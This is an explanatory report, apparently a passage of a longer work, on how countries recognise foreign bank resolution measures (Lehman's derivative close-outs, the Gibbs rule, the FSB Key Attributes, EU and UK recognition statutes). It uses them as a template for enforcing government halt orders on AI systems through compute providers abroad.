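# Cross-border recognition of bank resolution actions as a template for AI halt orders

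## Lehman Brothers and why an emergency order stops at the border

In a bank resolution, a public body called the resolution authority takes control of a failing bank and restructures it or winds it down outside ordinary insolvency. Cross-border recognition is the law and contract terms through which other countries give effect to these emergency measures. Large banks borrow, trade and hold assets in many countries, so an order from the home authority, in the bank's own country, achieves little unless it also takes effect in the host countries, the other places where the bank operates. A government that orders a company to shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system faces a similar difficulty when the computers are abroad or foreign law governs the contracts for their use.

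Most of the present banking arrangements are a response to the failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers. Its parent company, Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. (LBHI), filed for protection under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code on 15 September 2008. The group had 209 registered subsidiaries in twenty-one countries, according to *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014), by Fleming and Sarkar of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They trace much of the complexity of the proceedings that followed to Lehman's derivatives.

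### Derivatives and the right to end them early

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something outside it, such as an interest rate, an exchange rate or the solvency of a third company. Many American municipalities and non-profits had borrowed at floating interest rates and then signed interest rate swaps with Lehman, under which they paid Lehman a fixed rate and received a floating one. If market rates fell, a town still paid the fixed rate but received less from Lehman. The swap was then a liability for the town, which traders call "out of the money", and an asset for Lehman, which was "in the money".

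Firms that trade derivatives privately usually do so under a standard contract, the Master Agreement of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association. One Master Agreement can cover thousands of trades between the same two firms. It lists events of default, bankruptcy among them, and when one occurs the other firm has an early termination right: it may end all the trades together and claim their value. Using the right is called closing out. The surviving firm terminates the trades, puts a value on each, nets the gains against the losses, and pays or claims the balance:

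claim = net value of the trades + unpaid amounts − collateral held

Suppose a fund has three trades with a bank, worth +$10 million, −$4 million and −$3 million to the fund, and holds $1 million of the bank's collateral. Closing out and netting the trades, then applying the collateral, leaves the fund with a $2 million claim on the bank. Without netting, the fund would owe the bank $7 million in full and would have to claim most of the $10 million alongside other creditors.

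The law treats most other creditors less generously. A bankruptcy filing in the United States brings an automatic stay, which suspends the right to terminate or enforce a contract. Congress exempted derivatives from the stay through provisions called safe harbours, so a swap counterparty can close out, keep the netted result and sell the collateral while a bondholder waits. A counterparty that used the swap to offset a risk elsewhere needs to replace that protection before prices move.

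Cross-default rights carried the parent's failure into the rest of the group. A cross-default right allows a firm to terminate its contract with one company because a related company, or another contract, has failed. The parent, LBHI, guaranteed almost all of its subsidiaries' derivatives, and under the Master Agreement a guarantor's bankruptcy counts as a default on the contract it guarantees. Lehman Brothers Special Financing (LBSF), a subsidiary with a large book of swaps, did not file for bankruptcy until 3 October, but its counterparties could terminate from 15 September.

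### The close-outs and what they cost

Lehman had more than 900,000 derivative trades under more than 6,000 contracts, with a face value of about $35 trillion. Face value is the sum used to calculate payments, and is far larger than the money at risk. Nobody has established the exact number of trades. Fleming and Sarkar found totals of 906,000, 930,000 and 1,178,000 in the estate's reports, and *Lehman Brothers' ADR Procedures for Resolving Its Derivative Contracts in Bankruptcy* (Olejnik, 2012) gives 1.2 million trades with about 6,500 counterparties.

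By 13 November 2008, some 733,000 of these trades had ended. About 80 percent of LBSF's counterparties terminated within five weeks of the parent's filing, the largest termination of derivatives on record. Some contracts ended automatically, but others needed written notice. Most firms that owed Lehman money chose not to send notice, and they also stopped paying, because the Master Agreement allowed them to withhold payments from a party in default. Lehman's estate had to ask the court for special procedures to recover value from these firms.

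Agreeing on prices took far longer than terminating the trades. The Master Agreement based the claim largely on the cost of replacing each trade, and in the autumn of 2008 the gap between buying and selling prices was very wide. According to Lehman, the Japanese bank Nomura appeared to owe it $484 million before termination, but afterwards claimed $217 million from Lehman using a different valuation method. Lehman's estate had settled only 6 percent of its derivatives contracts by July 2009, and about 1,000 remained open at the start of 2013.

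Other Lehman companies lost money too. The group's American broker-dealer held exchange-traded positions largely as hedges for swaps that LBHI guaranteed. Once the swaps terminated, the positions no longer hedged anything and became bets on the market, and their forced sale cost the broker-dealer more than $1.2 billion. The outcome was better where a clearing house stood between the traders. LCH.Clearnet dealt with a Lehman portfolio of 66,000 interest rate swaps within three weeks and without loss to other market participants.

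How much value the bankruptcy destroyed is disputed. The best-known estimate of the cost of filing so abruptly, up to $75 billion, appears in the 2010 report of Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner. It includes $48 billion of derivatives receivables that an orderly process could have saved. Such estimates rely on the restructuring firm Alvarez & Marsal, which ran the bankrupt estate and, The Independent reported, prepared a report for the court on the losses. Its co-founder Bryan Marsal called the unplanned filing an "unconscionable waste of value". The estate was hardly a neutral judge of what its counterparties had taken, because it was in dispute with many of them. Fleming and Sarkar record an opposing view that the estate lost little on its derivatives, because counterparties had at first overstated claims that the court later overturned.

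A later, more careful estimate by Denison, Fleming and Sarkar (2019) on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, put the value destroyed lower, at $46 billion to $63 billion, or 15 to 21 percent of Lehman's assets before bankruptcy. The upper figure consists of $6 billion in fees and expenses, $15 billion for the time creditors' money was tied up, up to $19 billion in indirect costs and $23 billion in lost relationships with companies whose shares Lehman had underwritten. They caution that general economic distress probably caused part of this, and they leave out the cost of winding up subsidiaries outside the US courts. They also don't list close-out losses separately, so the contested $48 billion figure is the only one that isolates derivatives.

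### Why a foreign contract does not respond

US law allowed the close-outs, so they happened without any foreign court defying an American order. Lehman is therefore an example of mass termination when no stay applies. After 2008, governments began giving resolution authorities the power to impose stays, which raised the question of whether a stay ordered in Washington would bind a counterparty in London or Tokyo.

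Public powers are territorial. American officials cannot seize a bond in a London account, and an English judge hearing a contract claim applies the rules that English law prescribes. Those rules do not include an American emergency statute unless English law provides for it. On the morning that LBHI filed for bankruptcy in New York, Lehman's British broker-dealer entered administration, a UK insolvency procedure. Assets that the American broker-dealer had traded through it became tied up there, and the British company demanded more than $8 billion from its American affiliate.

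Insolvency scholars have long disagreed over whether an order should stop at the border. As Ramos and Solana (2020) explain in *Bank Resolution and Creditor Distribution*, universalists want a single procedure under a single law that every country recognises, because it is cheaper and treats all creditors by one standard. Territorialists answer that the local authority has a duty to protect local creditors and a foreign one does not. Ramos and Solana also cite the economist Dirk Schoenmaker's argument that countries can have any two of financial stability, cross-border financial integration and national control over financial policy, but not all three. They observe that states seldom give up sovereignty in full, and that the realistic substitute is for states to commit in advance to recognising one another's measures.

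A government still has some indirect reach beyond its borders. A US court can punish a London bank that has a New York branch for ignoring its orders, wherever the bank did so. This power covers the largest dealers fairly well, but it is much weaker against a foreign pension fund or insurer with no business in the United States.

For contracts, the harder obstacle is governing law. This is the national law that decides what a contract means and how its obligations can be changed or ended. The parties choose it, often from a country where neither is based, and English and New York law dominate in international finance. Ramos and Solana note that some legal systems are reluctant to let any other law change a contract, even in insolvency.

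The best-known version of this reluctance is England's Gibbs rule, named after *Antony Gibbs & Sons v La Société Industrielle et Commerciale des Métaux*, an 1890 Court of Appeal decision. A French company had agreed to buy copper under contracts governed by English law, then went into liquidation in France and argued that the French proceedings had released it from the sellers' claims. The court held that a release under French law was no defence to a claim on an English contract. In general, a foreign insolvency does not discharge a debt governed by English law unless the creditor has submitted to the foreign proceedings, for instance by filing a claim in them.

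English courts still apply the Gibbs rule in cases about banks. In 2017 the International Bank of Azerbaijan restructured its debts under Azerbaijani law, through a plan that bound all creditors after a vote. Some holders of English-law debt did not take part. The bank's representative accepted that Gibbs preserved their claims, but asked the English courts for a stay without time limit, which would have prevented the creditors from ever enforcing them. In 2018 the Court of Appeal refused because a permanent stay would, in effect, have done what the rule forbids.

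Defenders of Gibbs say that a lender who insists on English law has bargained, and often paid, for protection against a foreign legislature that might favour a local debtor. Critics object that English courts treat an English bankruptcy as discharging foreign-law debts but deny foreign bankruptcies the same effect on English-law debts. Gibbs can also limit a foreign bail-in, in which a resolution authority cuts a failing bank's debts or turns them into shares. If a foreign authority halves the debt on a bond governed by English law, and no statute or contract term makes the cut binding, the holder can sue in London for the whole amount.

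A short stay is a milder measure because it postpones a right and leaves the debt intact, so Gibbs does not settle whether it is enforceable abroad. But an early termination right is a contract term, and a court outside the home country needs some legal ground for ignoring it. ISDA (2015) told its members that the enforceability of such stays in foreign jurisdictions was "not certain". The exception for creditors who submit suggests one remedy, obtaining consent beforehand. In a contractual recognition clause, a party agrees in advance to be bound by a named foreign authority's measures, whatever law governs the contract.

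### One transaction, two answers

The Lehman bankruptcy led to a direct conflict over governing law in litigation about a term called the flip clause. The transactions came from a Lehman programme called Dante, which had about $12.5 billion of notes outstanding in some 180 series. The UK Supreme Court's *Belmont Park Investments PTY Limited v BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited* (2011) describes one representative series in full.

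Lehman set up a shell company in Ireland, Saphir Finance, which sold notes to Australian investors and spent the proceeds on highly rated securities. A trustee held these securities as collateral. LBSF then signed a swap with Saphir, under which LBSF would supply the money due to the noteholders and receive the income from the collateral. If enough companies on an agreed list of about 260 defaulted, the noteholders would lose principal and LBSF would owe them less. In effect the investors were selling insurance against those defaults. On one A$70 million series, investors would lose nothing from the first A$126 million of losses on the list, and would lose all their principal if losses reached A$196 million.

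Both LBSF and the noteholders had claims on the collateral. LBSF ranked first unless it became the defaulting party, including through a bankruptcy filing by LBSF or its parent. The noteholders would then rank first, a reversal called the flip. The flip mattered a great deal after September 2008 because markets expected many more defaults and the swaps had become very valuable to LBSF, so whoever ranked first would take most of the collateral.

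Perpetual, an Australian trustee company that held two series, sued in London, and English law governed all the documents. LBSF relied on the anti-deprivation rule in English insolvency law, which bars a contract from taking an asset away from a company when it goes bankrupt and so keeping it from creditors. LBSF lost in the High Court in July 2009 and in the Court of Appeal that November. The judges reasoned that the noteholders' money had bought the collateral and that LBSF's priority had been conditional from the start, so bankruptcy took nothing from LBSF. They added that the parent's filing had triggered the flip before LBSF went bankrupt.

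LBSF had meanwhile sued the trustee in New York. American law has its own version of the policy. The Bankruptcy Code makes unenforceable most ipso facto clauses, which are terms that modify a contract because a party has filed for bankruptcy. In January 2010, Judge James Peck of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York held that the flip was such a clause and that LBSF kept its first rank (*Memorandum Decision Granting Motion for Summary Judgment and Declaring Applicable Payment Priorities*). The trustee had urged him to defer to the English judgments because English law governed the contracts, but he declined. *Lehman Court Finds Payment Priority Provision Is Unenforceable Ipso Facto Clause* (2010), a client memo from the law firm Cadwalader, explains that he also found the safe harbour for swaps did not protect the flip, because the priority terms lay outside the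 swap agreement itself. A commentator for the American Bankruptcy Institute described the English and American outcomes as "diametrically opposite".

The trustee now risked being ordered to pay the noteholders first under English law and Lehman first under American law. Both courts foresaw this. The High Court wrote to Judge Peck that it had limited itself to a declaration of English law, and asked him to go no further than a declaration of his own if he disagreed. He agreed, and neither court ordered the trustee to pay anyone. The parties settled before either appeal was heard, so no tribunal decided which answer should prevail. The conflict went unresolved even though the two legal systems are closely related and the judges were writing to each other and had months to do it.

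Noteholders in other series continued the English case, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the flip in July 2011, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reported. In June 2016 another New York bankruptcy judge ruled in *Lehman Bros. Special Financing Inc. v. Bank of America National Ass'n*, LBSF's suit against some 250 noteholders. She found that some of the priority terms were ipso facto clauses, but held that the safe harbour protected the payments anyway. National Law Review's *Lehman Brothers Court Holds Swap Safe Harbor Protects Flip Transactions* notes that she expressly rejected part of Judge Peck's reasoning. Her ruling brought the practical result in New York closer to the English one, almost eight years after Lehman failed.

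### What resolution changes

Chapter 11 is an ordinary insolvency procedure. A court oversees it, creditors file claims and vote on a plan, and the estate pays what it can when the disputes are over. *Effective Resolution of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2011), a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, objects that such procedures freeze a large bank's balance sheet, usually in several countries at once. The freeze cuts the bank off from the cash it needs to manage its positions, and its assets lose value quickly.

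Resolution aims to keep the vital parts of the bank working while its shareholders and unsecured creditors absorb the losses, though no creditor should end up worse off than in a liquidation. The resolution authority, an administrative body with a mandate to protect financial stability, can replace the managers, sell the business, move its essential contracts to a temporary company known as a bridge bank, or recapitalise the bank by bail-in. It may have only a weekend to decide.

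Resolution is more vulnerable at the border than bankruptcy because it has to happen faster. Moving a book of swaps to a bridge bank is pointless if the counterparties have closed out by Monday, so the authority needs a stay on early termination rights, usually a short one, and has no time to argue the matter before foreign judges. Courts in many countries can recognise foreign bankruptcy proceedings, as American courts do under Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, but Ramos and Solana argue that outside the European Union this system does not extend to resolution measures, which leaves a patchwork of partial solutions. The Financial Stability Board's consultation listed the absence of mutual recognition among the reasons why orderly resolution of a global bank was "virtually impossible" under the regimes of 2011. The effort to change that produced the Board's own standard, known as the Key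 Attributes, and the ISDA stay protocols.

### The parallel with an AI halt order

An AI halt order is a binding government order to stop training, running or giving access to an AI system. The comparison with banks starts with the June 2026 US order against two models made by the American developer Anthropic.

A developer in one country may rent processors from a compute provider, a company (often a cloud company) that hires out the machines on which AI systems are trained or run. The machines may be in a second country, and the law of a third may govern the rental contract. The developer's government can order the developer to stop, and if the developer obeys and still controls the system, the location of the machines hardly matters. But if the developer refuses or has lost control, or if a foreign customer is running its own copy, the government needs the compute provider to act across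 the border. If the provider cuts off the customer, the customer can sue for breach under the governing law, much as the holder of an English-law bond can sue despite a foreign bail-in. If the provider does not, it risks punishment in the country that issued the order, provided it has business there. The trustee in the flip clause litigation was in a similar position.

A stay, however, requires a counterparty to keep performing its contract rather than terminate it, while a halt order requires the provider to stop. A bail-in changes a debt on paper, so a court that recognises it need only dismiss the creditor's claim. To carry out a halt order abroad, someone at the foreign data centre has to switch off the processors.

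## The Financial Stability Board's standard for cross-border resolution

The G20, a forum of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 in response to the financial crisis. The FSB brings together national authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions and international groups of regulators (FSB, 2015). Its secretariat is in Basel. The FSB cannot take over a bank or order a government to act, and its decisions are not legally binding.

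### A standard without a treaty

In October 2011 the FSB adopted twelve "Key Attributes", the features it considers necessary in any country's resolution regime. G20 leaders endorsed them at Cannes the next month. The wording of the attributes has not changed since. A later edition, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), added annexes on sharing information between authorities and on applying the standard to insurers, clearing houses and client assets. The annexes are guidance, not part of the standard.

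Lawyers call rules of this kind soft law. Guo's doctoral thesis, *Recognition of foreign bank resolution actions* (2020), gives two reasons why financial regulators rely on it. Governments can fit a standard to their own legal systems, and they avoid the long negotiations that a treaty needs. The Institute of International Finance, an industry association, nevertheless suggested an international convention as a possible ultimate goal in *Making Resolution Robust* (2012). Guo found no treaty on cross-border bank resolution in 2020, and noted that the 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign civil judgments expressly excludes the resolution of financial institutions.

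The pressure to comply is therefore political. Governments have publicly endorsed the standard, and the FSB checks their laws against it in peer reviews. Mondaq's *Financial Stability Board reports on progress on implementation of bank resolution regimes* summarised the review of March 2016, which found that the jurisdictions with a full set of powers were mainly the home countries of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would disturb the world financial system. Bail-in and stays on early termination rights were among the powers most often missing elsewhere. After a review in 2019, the FSB asked members without a framework for resolution planning to report by June 2020 on what they were doing about it, according to the research firm Finadium. A government that ignores such a request breaks no law, though it may lose standing with its peers.

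The effect of that pressure depends on whose interests a rule serves. Guo draws on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who argue that states follow international rules when it suits them. A domestic resolution regime suits most states because it protects their own depositors and taxpayers. Recognising a foreign authority's measure is harder to justify at home, since local creditors may bear losses that benefit another country's financial system. Guo reports steady progress on domestic regimes and slow progress on cross-border ones, which fits this explanation. Initial enthusiasm for the standard also varied. According to *The Political Economy of Post-crisis International Standards for Resolving Financial Institutions*, the United States and the United Kingdom had an incentive to promote international rules on resolution, and the European Union followed.

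### Termination rights and the two-day stay

Key Attributes 4.2 and 4.3 deal with the mass close-outs that followed Lehman's bankruptcy. Under 4.2, a bank's entry into resolution, or the use of a resolution power, should not by itself entitle a counterparty to terminate its contract. The protection applies only while someone keeps performing the contract's main obligations, such as paying and delivering collateral.

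Under Key Attribute 4.3, if the law or the contract still gives the counterparty a right to terminate, the resolution authority should be able to stay that right for a strictly limited time, "for example, for a period not exceeding 2 business days". The stay covers only rights that arise from the resolution itself. If the bank misses a payment or fails to return collateral on the due date, the counterparty can close out at once, even during the stay. Countries may make the stay automatic or leave it to the authority's discretion, but its start and end must be clear.

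Suppose a bank enters resolution on a Friday night and the authority imposes a two-day stay. The bank's swap counterparties cannot use the resolution as grounds to terminate on Monday or Tuesday. During the stay, the authority might move the swaps to a solvent bridge bank. Under Key Attribute 3.3 the transfer should not count as a default either, so the counterparties would have no resolution-related reason to terminate. The stay is useful only if the authority already has a plan, because if it has neither moved the swaps nor restored the bank by the end of Tuesday, the counterparties can exercise their rights as the Lehman counterparties did.

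Key Attribute 11.7 applies a similar idea to the service contracts on which a bank depends.

### Compensation in place of reversal

Because resolution usually moves too fast for courts to hear creditors first, their main protection under the Key Attributes is money afterwards. Under 5.2, a creditor left worse off than in a liquidation should have a right to compensation:

compensation = liquidation payout − value received in resolution, if this is more than zero

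Suppose a creditor with a €100 claim would have recovered €40 in a liquidation. If the bail-in leaves the creditor with shares and reduced debt worth €35, the compensation is €5. Creditors and authorities can easily dispute the €40, because it is an estimate for a liquidation that never happened.

Under 5.5, legislation should not allow court actions that could constrain or reverse measures that an authority took within its legal powers and in good faith. Courts should award compensation instead, where it is justified. This leaves room to challenge an authority that exceeded its powers, and 5.4 preserves legal remedies that a country's constitution protects. In countries that require a court order before resolution can begin, authorities should allow for the time this takes when they plan.

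The rule is justified on practical grounds. If a judge cancelled a transfer three weeks later, the bridge bank's customers, counterparties and new lenders would already have relied on it. The disadvantage is that creditors with sound objections get money later and never regain their original position. Under a similar rule for AI halt orders, a customer wrongly cut off from its processors would receive damages, possibly long after the delay had ruined its project.

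Under the Key Attributes, resolution officials should also be protected from liability for actions taken in good faith, including actions in support of a foreign resolution (2.6). So should the failing bank's directors when they comply with the authority's decisions (5.3). A compute provider that obeyed a foreign halt order would fall into neither group and would need its own protection.

### What a host country should do

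Key Attribute 7 sets out how authorities in different countries should cooperate. How this works depends largely on whether the bank operates abroad through a branch, which is an office of the bank itself, or a subsidiary, which is a separate company under local law. In both cases, the host country's law governs what happens to property on its territory.

Under 7.5, countries should have transparent and expedited processes for giving effect to foreign resolution measures, either by recognising them or by taking supporting measures under their own resolution law. For example, if the home authority creates a bridge bank, the host authority could order the transfer of local property to it. Both methods are meant to give the home authority rapid control of the local branch, the shares in a local subsidiary or other local assets. The host may make its help conditional on equitable treatment of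 creditors in the foreign proceeding. Under 7.4, no country should discriminate against creditors because of their nationality or the place where their claim is located or payable.

These provisions respond to the territorialist complaint that foreign officials neglect local creditors, but a host authority may still prefer to act alone. Key Attribute 7.1 therefore calls for a legal mandate that strongly encourages authorities to cooperate. Under 7.2, a country's laws should not trigger action automatically when another country intervenes in a bank, for example by closing the local branch as soon as the home authority steps in. But 7.2 also reserves the host's right to act on its own where it needs to protect domestic stability and international cooperation has failed.

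Under Key Attribute 7.3, a host authority should act on its own initiative over a local branch only in exceptional cases, when the home authority is not acting or takes too little account of the host's financial stability. It should notify and consult the home authority first. The host, not a tribunal, decides whether these conditions are met, and it does so under the pressure of a crisis.

Guo points out that home authorities have no legal obligation to give due weight to host countries' interests, and that hosts may refuse recognition to protect themselves. Under Key Attribute 2.3, authorities should consider the effects of their actions abroad, but this is part of the same non-binding standard. As long as the home authority's duty is this weak, a host has good reason to keep the exception that lets it refuse recognition. Recognition is therefore least certain when the two countries' interests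 diverge most.

### Crisis management groups

The FSB tries to reduce distrust among officials by having them work together before a crisis. Under Key Attribute 8, the home and main host authorities of each G-SIB should maintain a crisis management group. Its members include supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and the bodies responsible for deposit guarantees. The group reviews the bank's resolution plan and discusses whether it would work.

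Under Key Attribute 9, the same authorities should sign a cooperation agreement for each bank. It should specify each authority's role before and during a crisis, how the authorities will share confidential information, and how they would carry out measures such as a bail-in across borders. The home authority agrees to inform and consult the hosts before any significant action, and the hosts agree to do the same before acting on their own. Senior officials should meet at least once a year to test the resolution strategy. The authorities should disclose that an agreement exists but need not publish its contents.

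Guo also classes these agreements as non-binding, so they cannot make a host-country court give effect to a resolution action. They still help, because a host authority that has spent years examining the plan can decide in hours whether to support it.

Some countries outside a bank's crisis management group could still be badly hurt by its failure, so the FSB published guidance in 2015 on cooperating with them. The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) recounts that during the bank failures of 2023, communication inside the groups was generally effective, but authorities outside them had problems with the timing, content and channels of information. The FSB later surveyed its members and found the guidance mostly adequate but unevenly applied. Few host authorities had used the procedure for assessing whether a foreign bank was important to their own market.

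Authorities in the survey said that the need for information depends partly on whether the resolution strategy expects a host to recognise measures. They also said that, because of time zones, the first markets to open after a weekend resolution may be in countries outside the group, where officials have to answer for decisions they took no part in. Larger groups would reduce this problem, but members would speak less candidly and confidential information would be harder to protect.

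### The 2015 Principles

Key Attribute 7.5 gives little detail on how recognition should work. At their St Petersburg summit in 2013, G20 leaders asked the FSB for proposals to increase legal certainty in cross-border resolution. The FSB responded with a consultation, *Cross-border Recognition of Resolution Action* (2014), which drew 26 comment letters. Many respondents called recognition fundamental to effective resolution, according to the FSB's *Overview of Responses to the Public Consultation to Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness* (2015). The FSB published the final *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* on 3 November 2015.

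The Principles cover a bank that has a branch or subsidiary abroad. They also cover a bank that is not established in another country but has assets, liabilities or contracts there or under its law. An example is a bank that has sold English-law bonds but has no office in England. The Gibbs rule protects this kind of debt from foreign measures.

The FSB emphasised comprehensive statutes. A contract clause binds only the parties to contracts that contain it, so it does not bind a tax authority, a supplier or anyone else with a claim on local assets. A statute can bind all of them, including holders of old bonds who would never agree to new terms. In a response to the consultation, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Schwarcz (2014) likewise argued that statutes remove the obstacles to cross-border resolution more effectively than contracts.

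Parliaments are slow, however, and a bank could fail before they acted. The FSB therefore supported contractual recognition as "critical pending the adoption of such statutory frameworks", and added that clauses could complement the statutes afterwards. Its consultation had concentrated on two cases where recognition was essential: stays on early termination and cross-default rights in financial contracts, and bail-in of debt governed by foreign law. In both, the bank already has a contract with the party whose consent it needs, so it can ask for the clause when it signs or renews. A compute provider also has a contract with its customer and can ask for a clause in the same way.

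The FSB wanted statutory frameworks to give prompt effect to foreign resolution actions, through the recognition or supporting measures described in 7.5. Guo considers the international rules too general to guide legislators and proposes ten principles for national laws. Under these, a host country should give a foreign measure immediate effect, by enforcing it directly or by supporting it, and should recognise the foreign officials in charge. It should not demand reciprocity, meaning proof that the other country would do the same. It could refuse if the measure discriminated against creditors, threatened the host's financial stability or imposed material costs on its budget, but should interpret the last two exceptions narrowly. It could not refuse merely because the two countries' laws differ or because of the parties' choice of governing law. A country that adopted the principle on governing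 law would have to set aside a rule like Gibbs for bank resolution.

### Which countries still lack the powers

The FSB does not publish a list of countries without recognition powers. Its January 2026 report, the fourteenth on implementing the standard, has a table of bank resolution powers in 25 jurisdictions as of 30 September 2025. The table covers eight items, including bail-in, temporary stays and resolution planning, but not the recognition process in 7.5. The entries are largely the authorities' own assessments, and the FSB warns that having a legal power does not mean a resolution will succeed.

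The table still matters for recognition, because a host can support a foreign measure only with powers it has. A country whose law does not allow the bail-in of senior bonds cannot use its own bail-in power to support a foreign bail-in of those bonds. The FSB's notes list several such limits.

| Jurisdiction | Limit or pending reform recorded by the FSB |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Korea, Türkiye | Reforms to some resolution powers still under development |
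| China, Singapore | Bail-in covers subordinated debt; senior debt is generally exempt unless it contains a bail-in clause |
| India | The relevant powers do not extend to state-owned banks |
| Japan | Unclear whether creditors' claims can become shares, as the standard requires |
| Saudi Arabia | Resolution law in force since 2021, but implementing rules still pending |
| Switzerland | Legislative changes in preparation to increase legal certainty |

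Guo's comparison of the European Union, the United States and China addresses recognition more directly, though it dates from 2020. She found that none of the three had clear rules on every issue. The EU had a dedicated procedure with gaps, the United States relied on a bankruptcy chapter that excludes foreign banks with American branches, and China required a treaty or reciprocity. She says such gaps arise because some governments have little incentive to cooperate, while others are willing but have only vague standards to work from.

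The FSB acknowledges that the problem is unsolved. In the latest round of assessments, which covered 29 G-SIBs, resolution authorities listed cross-border bail-in among the main challenges for some banks. The FSB has set up a task force on carrying out bail-ins, whose work includes recognition abroad. The FSB also says the legal recognition of transfers to a buyer or bridge bank needs further attention.

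The FSB attributes the remaining weaknesses to "execution gaps rather than policy gaps" and planned no major changes to its bank standards for 2026. That diagnosis is hard to check in the case of recognition because the FSB publishes no country-by-country data on it. It also seems to conflict with Guo's finding that the standard is too vague for legislators to follow.

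## Recognition by statute and how courts applied it

Inside the European Union (EU), one member state's bank resolution measure takes effect in the others without anyone's approval. The EU and the United Kingdom give effect to measures from other countries only after one of their own authorities agrees, and that authority may refuse on listed grounds. The United States has no statute for recognising a foreign bank resolution.

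### Automatic effect between EU states

The EU's rule predates the financial crisis. It is set out in Directive 2001/24/EC, which each member state must carry into its own national law. The directive makes the member state that licensed a bank responsible for reorganising it or winding it up if it fails. This home state's decisions follow its own law and have the same effect in the other member states as at home. Ramos and Solana point out that this goes further than the EU's ordinary insolvency rules, which let another country where the company has an establishment open a secondary proceeding. The rules for banks do not allow one.

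The directive makes exceptions to home law for rights over property in another member state, such as a mortgage, and for netting agreements governed by a different law. Creditors in other member states must receive the same treatment and ranking as home creditors with equivalent claims. Ramos and Solana ask which country's law decides what counts as equivalent, since a claim created under one legal system may have no exact counterpart in another.

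In 2014, the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive (BRRD) required every member state to give its resolution authority a common set of powers, including bail-in and transfers to a bridge bank. It also amended the 2001 directive so that actions taken under these powers have automatic effect across the EU. Article 66 of the BRRD separately requires member states to enforce each other's transfers and bail-ins, even when their own law governs the contract or when the property is on their territory. A creditor cannot use that local law to challenge the measure. Between member states, this overrides a rule like Gibbs.

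### Recognition on request

Articles 94 and 95 of the BRRD govern the recognition of measures from outside the EU, unless the EU has an agreement with the country concerned. Where a foreign bank has significant operations in several member states, their resolution authorities decide jointly, in a European resolution college, whether to recognise the measure. If they cannot agree, each authority decides for itself.

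Article 95 allows an authority to refuse on any of five grounds:

- Recognition would harm financial stability in its own country or in another member state. For example, local banks might hold so many of the failing bank's bonds that a foreign bail-in would endanger them too.
- The authority needs to act independently over the foreign bank's local branch to achieve one of the objectives of resolution, such as keeping an essential service running.
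- Local creditors, and depositors in particular, would receive worse treatment than creditors in the home country with similar legal rights.
- Recognition would have material fiscal implications, meaning a significant cost to the member state's public finances.
- The effects of recognition would be contrary to national law.

Unequal treatment is the easiest ground to test, because an authority can compare what two depositors with the same rights would receive. The financial stability and fiscal cost grounds depend on forecasts that officials must make within hours and that a court would find hard to contradict. The national law ground is potentially the widest. A foreign bail-in will often include debts that local law would have excluded, so a suspicious authority could nearly always find a conflict.

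Guo considers the EU's approach advanced because an administrative authority, rather than a court, decides on recognition, which suits the speed of resolution. But she calls the provisions "overly simple". They don't settle whether the host must recognise the foreign officials in charge, or whether recognition brings a moratorium, which would suspend payments and keep local creditors from seizing assets in the meantime. The EU has since reused the model for other financial firms. Better Regulation, a database of financial rules, reproduces an almost identical list of grounds for clearing houses, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/1* (2025), on the resolution of insurers, has articles on recognition and refusal.

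The United Kingdom adopted its version while it was still a member state. Under section 89H of the *Banking Act 2009*, in force since January 2015, the Bank of England must recognise, partly recognise or refuse to recognise a resolution action against a foreign bank or its parent company once it receives notice of the action. Any of these decisions needs the approval of the Treasury, the finance ministry. The Bank of England's *International co-ordination* presents this duty as the British implementation of Key Attribute 7. Under section 89I, a recognised action has the same legal effects in the United Kingdom as if British law had authorised it. A recognised foreign bail-in would therefore reduce an English-law bond that the Gibbs rule would otherwise protect.

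Without a duty to decide, an authority could stay silent and leave creditors and counterparties guessing. The matching British rule for clearing houses, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Third-country resolution actions*, permits refusal "only if" the Bank and the Treasury find that a listed condition is met. However, under a 2022 change to the government's sanctions on Russia, the Bank need not decide at all if the foreign bank is under those sanctions or if a sanctioned person owns or controls it, according to Better Regulation's *Disapplication of Banking Act 2009 requirement to recognise third-country resolution actions* (2022). A country can thus keep a recognition statute in force but exclude an adversary's banks from it.

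### The gap in the United States

Chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets the representative of a foreign insolvency proceeding ask an American bankruptcy court to recognise it and protect the debtor's assets. Congress based it on a model law from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. Chapter 15 excludes foreign banks with a US branch or agency, so the banks with the largest American operations generally cannot use it. Guo notes that even for other foreign banks, judges have discretion over most of the relief, which may not cover resolution measures. The United States also has no treaty in force with any country on enforcing each other's court judgments.

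American courts have been willing to enforce foreign restructurings of companies other than banks. In 2018 a New York bankruptcy court used Chapter 15 to enforce a Croatian settlement that had altered English-law debts of Agrokor, a food and retail group, and declined to follow the Gibbs rule.

Suppose a French bank with a New York branch has sold bonds under New York law, and the French authority halves the debt. A bondholder sues in New York for the full amount. The French authority cannot use Chapter 15, so it has to rely on comity, the respect that courts choose to give foreign official acts. It cannot know over the resolution weekend how a judge will rule. Regulators now require contract clauses in such bonds largely to avoid this uncertainty.

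### The Oak Finance loan

While the United Kingdom was still an EU member, its English courts heard a long dispute over the EU's system of automatic recognition. On 30 June 2014 Banco Espírito Santo (BES), Portugal's second-largest bank, agreed to borrow about $835 million from Oak Finance, a Luxembourg company that Goldman Sachs had formed. English law governed the loan, and the contract gave English courts exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute. BES received the money on 3 July. By the end of the month it had reported losses of more than $3.5 billion for the half-year and asked the central bank, the Bank of Portugal, for emergency cash.

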